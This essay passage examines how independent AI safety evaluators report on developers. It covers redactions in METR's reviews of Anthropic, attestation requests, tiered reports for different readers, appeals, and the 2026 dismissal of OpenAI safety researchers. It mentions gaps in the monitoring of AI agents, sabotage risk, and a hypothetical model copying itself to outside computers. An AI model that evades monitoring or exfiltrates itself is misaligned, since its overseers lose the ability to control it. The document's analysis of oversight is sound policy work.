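Next, OpenAI reads the draft report and asks the evaluator to remove the team's name and the length of the gap. Readers don't need the name, which could reveal a secret project, but they do need the length, because a three-hour gap would be far less worrying than a three-week one. If OpenAI insists on both redactions, the evaluator can at least tell readers that it had to leave out a detail they need to judge how serious the problem was.

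| What happens | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the account and allows the details | One team's agents ran without monitoring for three weeks |
| OpenAI confirms it but removes the length of the gap | Monitoring lapsed, and readers can't judge how seriously |
| OpenAI declines, but the records show the gap | Monitoring lapsed, according to the records |
| OpenAI declines, and the evaluator can't get the records | OpenAI refused an attestation, so the evaluator can't be sure that monitoring covered all internal use |

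The last result is still much better than silence, because the reader learns that something is missing from the evaluator's conclusion. But OpenAI might have declined because the engineer was mistaken. A better rule would require the company to confirm the statement, deny it with evidence or refuse to answer. Readers could then tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or didn't want to discuss the subject.

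### What Anthropic has redacted

Anthropic has published risk reports with some passages removed, and METR has compared them with the full versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons justified the removals, whether the company had fairly weighed the public's interest, and whether any missing passage was important to METR's disagreements with the report.

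METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redacted passages gave technical details of how Anthropic filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, and of the state of its internal research. Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. It covered how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, including an estimate of the increase in effective compute used in training. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers, but it did not publish the estimate.

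Readers also did not see some of the argument between METR and Anthropic. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version raised 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections by improving its report. Such improvements are a good reason for reviewers to share drafts, but they also make the company look more careful in the final report than it was at the start. METR disclosed the earlier totals in a footnote, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

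The next year's redactions were more troubling. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's latest risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Even a careful outside expert who studied everything Anthropic had published would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. She could correct that view only because METR was free to say whether the withheld evidence was better or worse than the public evidence.

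Two weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

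Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since the whole assessment was about how to do AI research faster. METR also had much deeper access than in 2025, so it saw more that a competitor would want, and it may have published more in total even after Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The larger redactions therefore don't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

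But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Independent experts would be most useful in this situation, but they can't help with evidence they haven't seen. A broker could arrange for a second evaluator to read the same material in confidence and publish its own interpretation.

Published conclusions can have an effect even when most of the evidence for them is withheld. NPR reported that METR's assessment had raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. If Anthropic had held a full veto over publication, it could have prevented that debate.

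### How much a redaction notice tells readers

A notice that important evidence is missing should make readers more suspicious, but how much more depends on how often the developer redacts harmless material. Suppose one report in ten rests on evidence that would alarm the public. If the developer removes important evidence from 90% of the alarming reports and 30% of the others, a notice raises the chance that a report is alarming from 10% to 25%. If the developer removes it from 80% of the others instead of 30%, a notice raises the chance to only 11%.

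A developer that redacts routinely can thus make the notices almost meaningless, even though it discloses that it redacts. If developers could redact only on narrow grounds, notices would be rarer and readers would learn more from each one. It would help even more if evaluators could always say whether the withheld evidence raised or lowered their confidence, as METR did in October. Without revealing a trade secret, a statement like "The withheld examples made us less confident" gives readers far more information than a blacked-out paragraph.

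### What should stay secret

Some details should stay out of public reports even if the developer is willing to publish them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for the international network of AI institutes, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. But it advises evaluators to withhold test material containing dangerous knowledge, findings from attacks on models that would help criminals, and enough test questions to stop developers from training on them. A report on a virology test could describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps include harmless invented examples, without revealing dangerous knowledge.

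The guidance also lists the minimum evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Removing one of these can distort a published result. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and its score on similar questions would probably lie between 74% and 89%. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to about 81% to 85%. If a developer let the evaluator publish the 83% but not the number of questions, readers couldn't tell which range applied.

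None of the Canadian categories covers a developer's commercial secrets. The argument for protecting them is that companies will show evaluators less if competitors can read everything afterwards. That is a good reason to withhold a training method or the size of a computing cluster, but a much weaker reason to withhold a finding that staff skipped a required test, because a competitor could learn little from it.

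### Different reports for different readers

ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. An evaluator could write a version for each. In the monitoring example, the public version would state that one team's agents had gone unmonitored for three weeks and that the evaluator was less confident in the company's safety claims as a result. A regulator would also get the team's name, the dates and the records. The developer would get all of this plus any technical weakness the evaluator had found in the monitoring software.

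Under Transluce's arrangement, the board committee already receives a second, unredacted version of the findings. That protects against managers hiding bad news from the board, but a regulator would be a more useful second reader because it doesn't answer to the company. With several versions, however, developers will want everything embarrassing kept in the confidential ones, and a regulator might read those and do nothing. The public version should therefore always include the main conclusion, the evaluator's confidence in it, and whether the confidential evidence strengthened or weakened that confidence.

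Registering the evaluator's plan would make missing results easier to notice. Before starting work, the evaluator would give a broker a dated list of its questions and methods, and the broker would publish the list with the report. If the plan contained twelve questions and the report answered nine, the evaluator would have to explain what happened to the other three. Researchers register clinical trials partly for the same reason. Apollo has done something similar by announcing the four claims it will assess at OpenAI, and it intends to list the questions it couldn't assess.

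Accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would also make reports clearer. Otherwise, an evaluator under pressure to produce an answer might write that it "found no evidence" of misbehaviour, which a reader could easily mistake for reassurance. In the monitoring example, an evaluator without the records can honestly conclude only that it doesn't know whether models misbehaved during those weeks. A developer or regulator should treat that as a reason to get the records, not as a pass.

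### Disputes over a redaction

Transluce can appeal a redaction through the same steps as a refusal of access, up to OpenAI's board committee. The appeal to a government body that Charnock and colleagues propose could also cover redactions. Appeals over redactions should be simpler than appeals over access, because both sides already know what the disputed passage contains. An arbitrator with security clearance could probably read a disputed paragraph and decide within a day or two.

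The evaluator could meanwhile publish the rest of the report on schedule, with the disputed paragraph blacked out and a note that an appeal was under way. The developer would then gain nothing by prolonging the appeal. If the arbitrator ruled for the evaluator, the evaluator would restore the paragraph, although fewer people would probably read the updated report than the original.

An evaluator who finds an immediate danger, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, should be free to tell the responsible government agency the same day, even if the public has to wait for the details.

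### Employees who talk to evaluators

An attestation request can expose the employee whose tip prompted it. If only three people knew that the monitoring was off, OpenAI could quickly work out which of them had told the evaluator. The evaluator could reduce the risk by asking for every team's records, or by putting the question in a long list. Neither precaution works well when very few people know the secret, so some employees may say nothing.

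A dispute in autumn 2026 gave OpenAI's staff more reason to be careful. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three people accused of passing information to an outside AI safety group. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

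OpenAI accused the researchers of violating its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

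In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny misconduct and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was happening, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, consulted his managers and understood that senior leaders supported the work.

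Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and Korbak and colleagues say that the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say that OpenAI never asked them about a board memo they were rumoured to have shared.

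These accounts conflict, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. A company must be able to dismiss employees who give away its secrets, including those who work on safety. But if the researchers' account is accurate, employees could lose their jobs for conversations that they and their managers had considered normal. Even if OpenAI is right about these three, other employees need to know which conversations are allowed. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, though the researchers, having been dismissed, are hardly neutral witnesses.

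They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. OpenAI has not ended the work, and in November it announced plans for two more METR assessments. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. The November agreements include some, such as approved contacts and attestation, but these rules restrict conversations as well as clarify them. That could weaken evaluations because, as Sydney Von Arx told NPR, employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

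Under OpenAI's general policies, an employee who tells an evaluator something without permission may have less protection than one who tells a regulator. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct in its policy on raising concerns. In its background to the policy, the company explains that it also prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, runs an anonymous reporting line, and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. An evaluator such as METR is a third party but not a government agency.

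AIWI, an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers find legal support, says OpenAI substantially revised its policy in 2026, expanding it from 3 pages to 13. AIWI still recommends getting professional legal advice rather than relying on a company's commitments alone. That is sensible for someone about to report a crime, but an engineer should be able to tell an evaluator that a monitor was switched off without needing a lawyer.

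A developer could close much of the gap by authorising its staff in advance to answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, and promising not to punish honest answers. The evaluator would still have to protect secrets and get permission before publishing them. If an employee had concerns outside that scope, a broker could hear them in confidence, remove details that identified her, and ask the developer to widen the assessment. The developer could be required to show an independent reviewer that an employee had knowingly broken a written rule before disciplining her over such a conversation.
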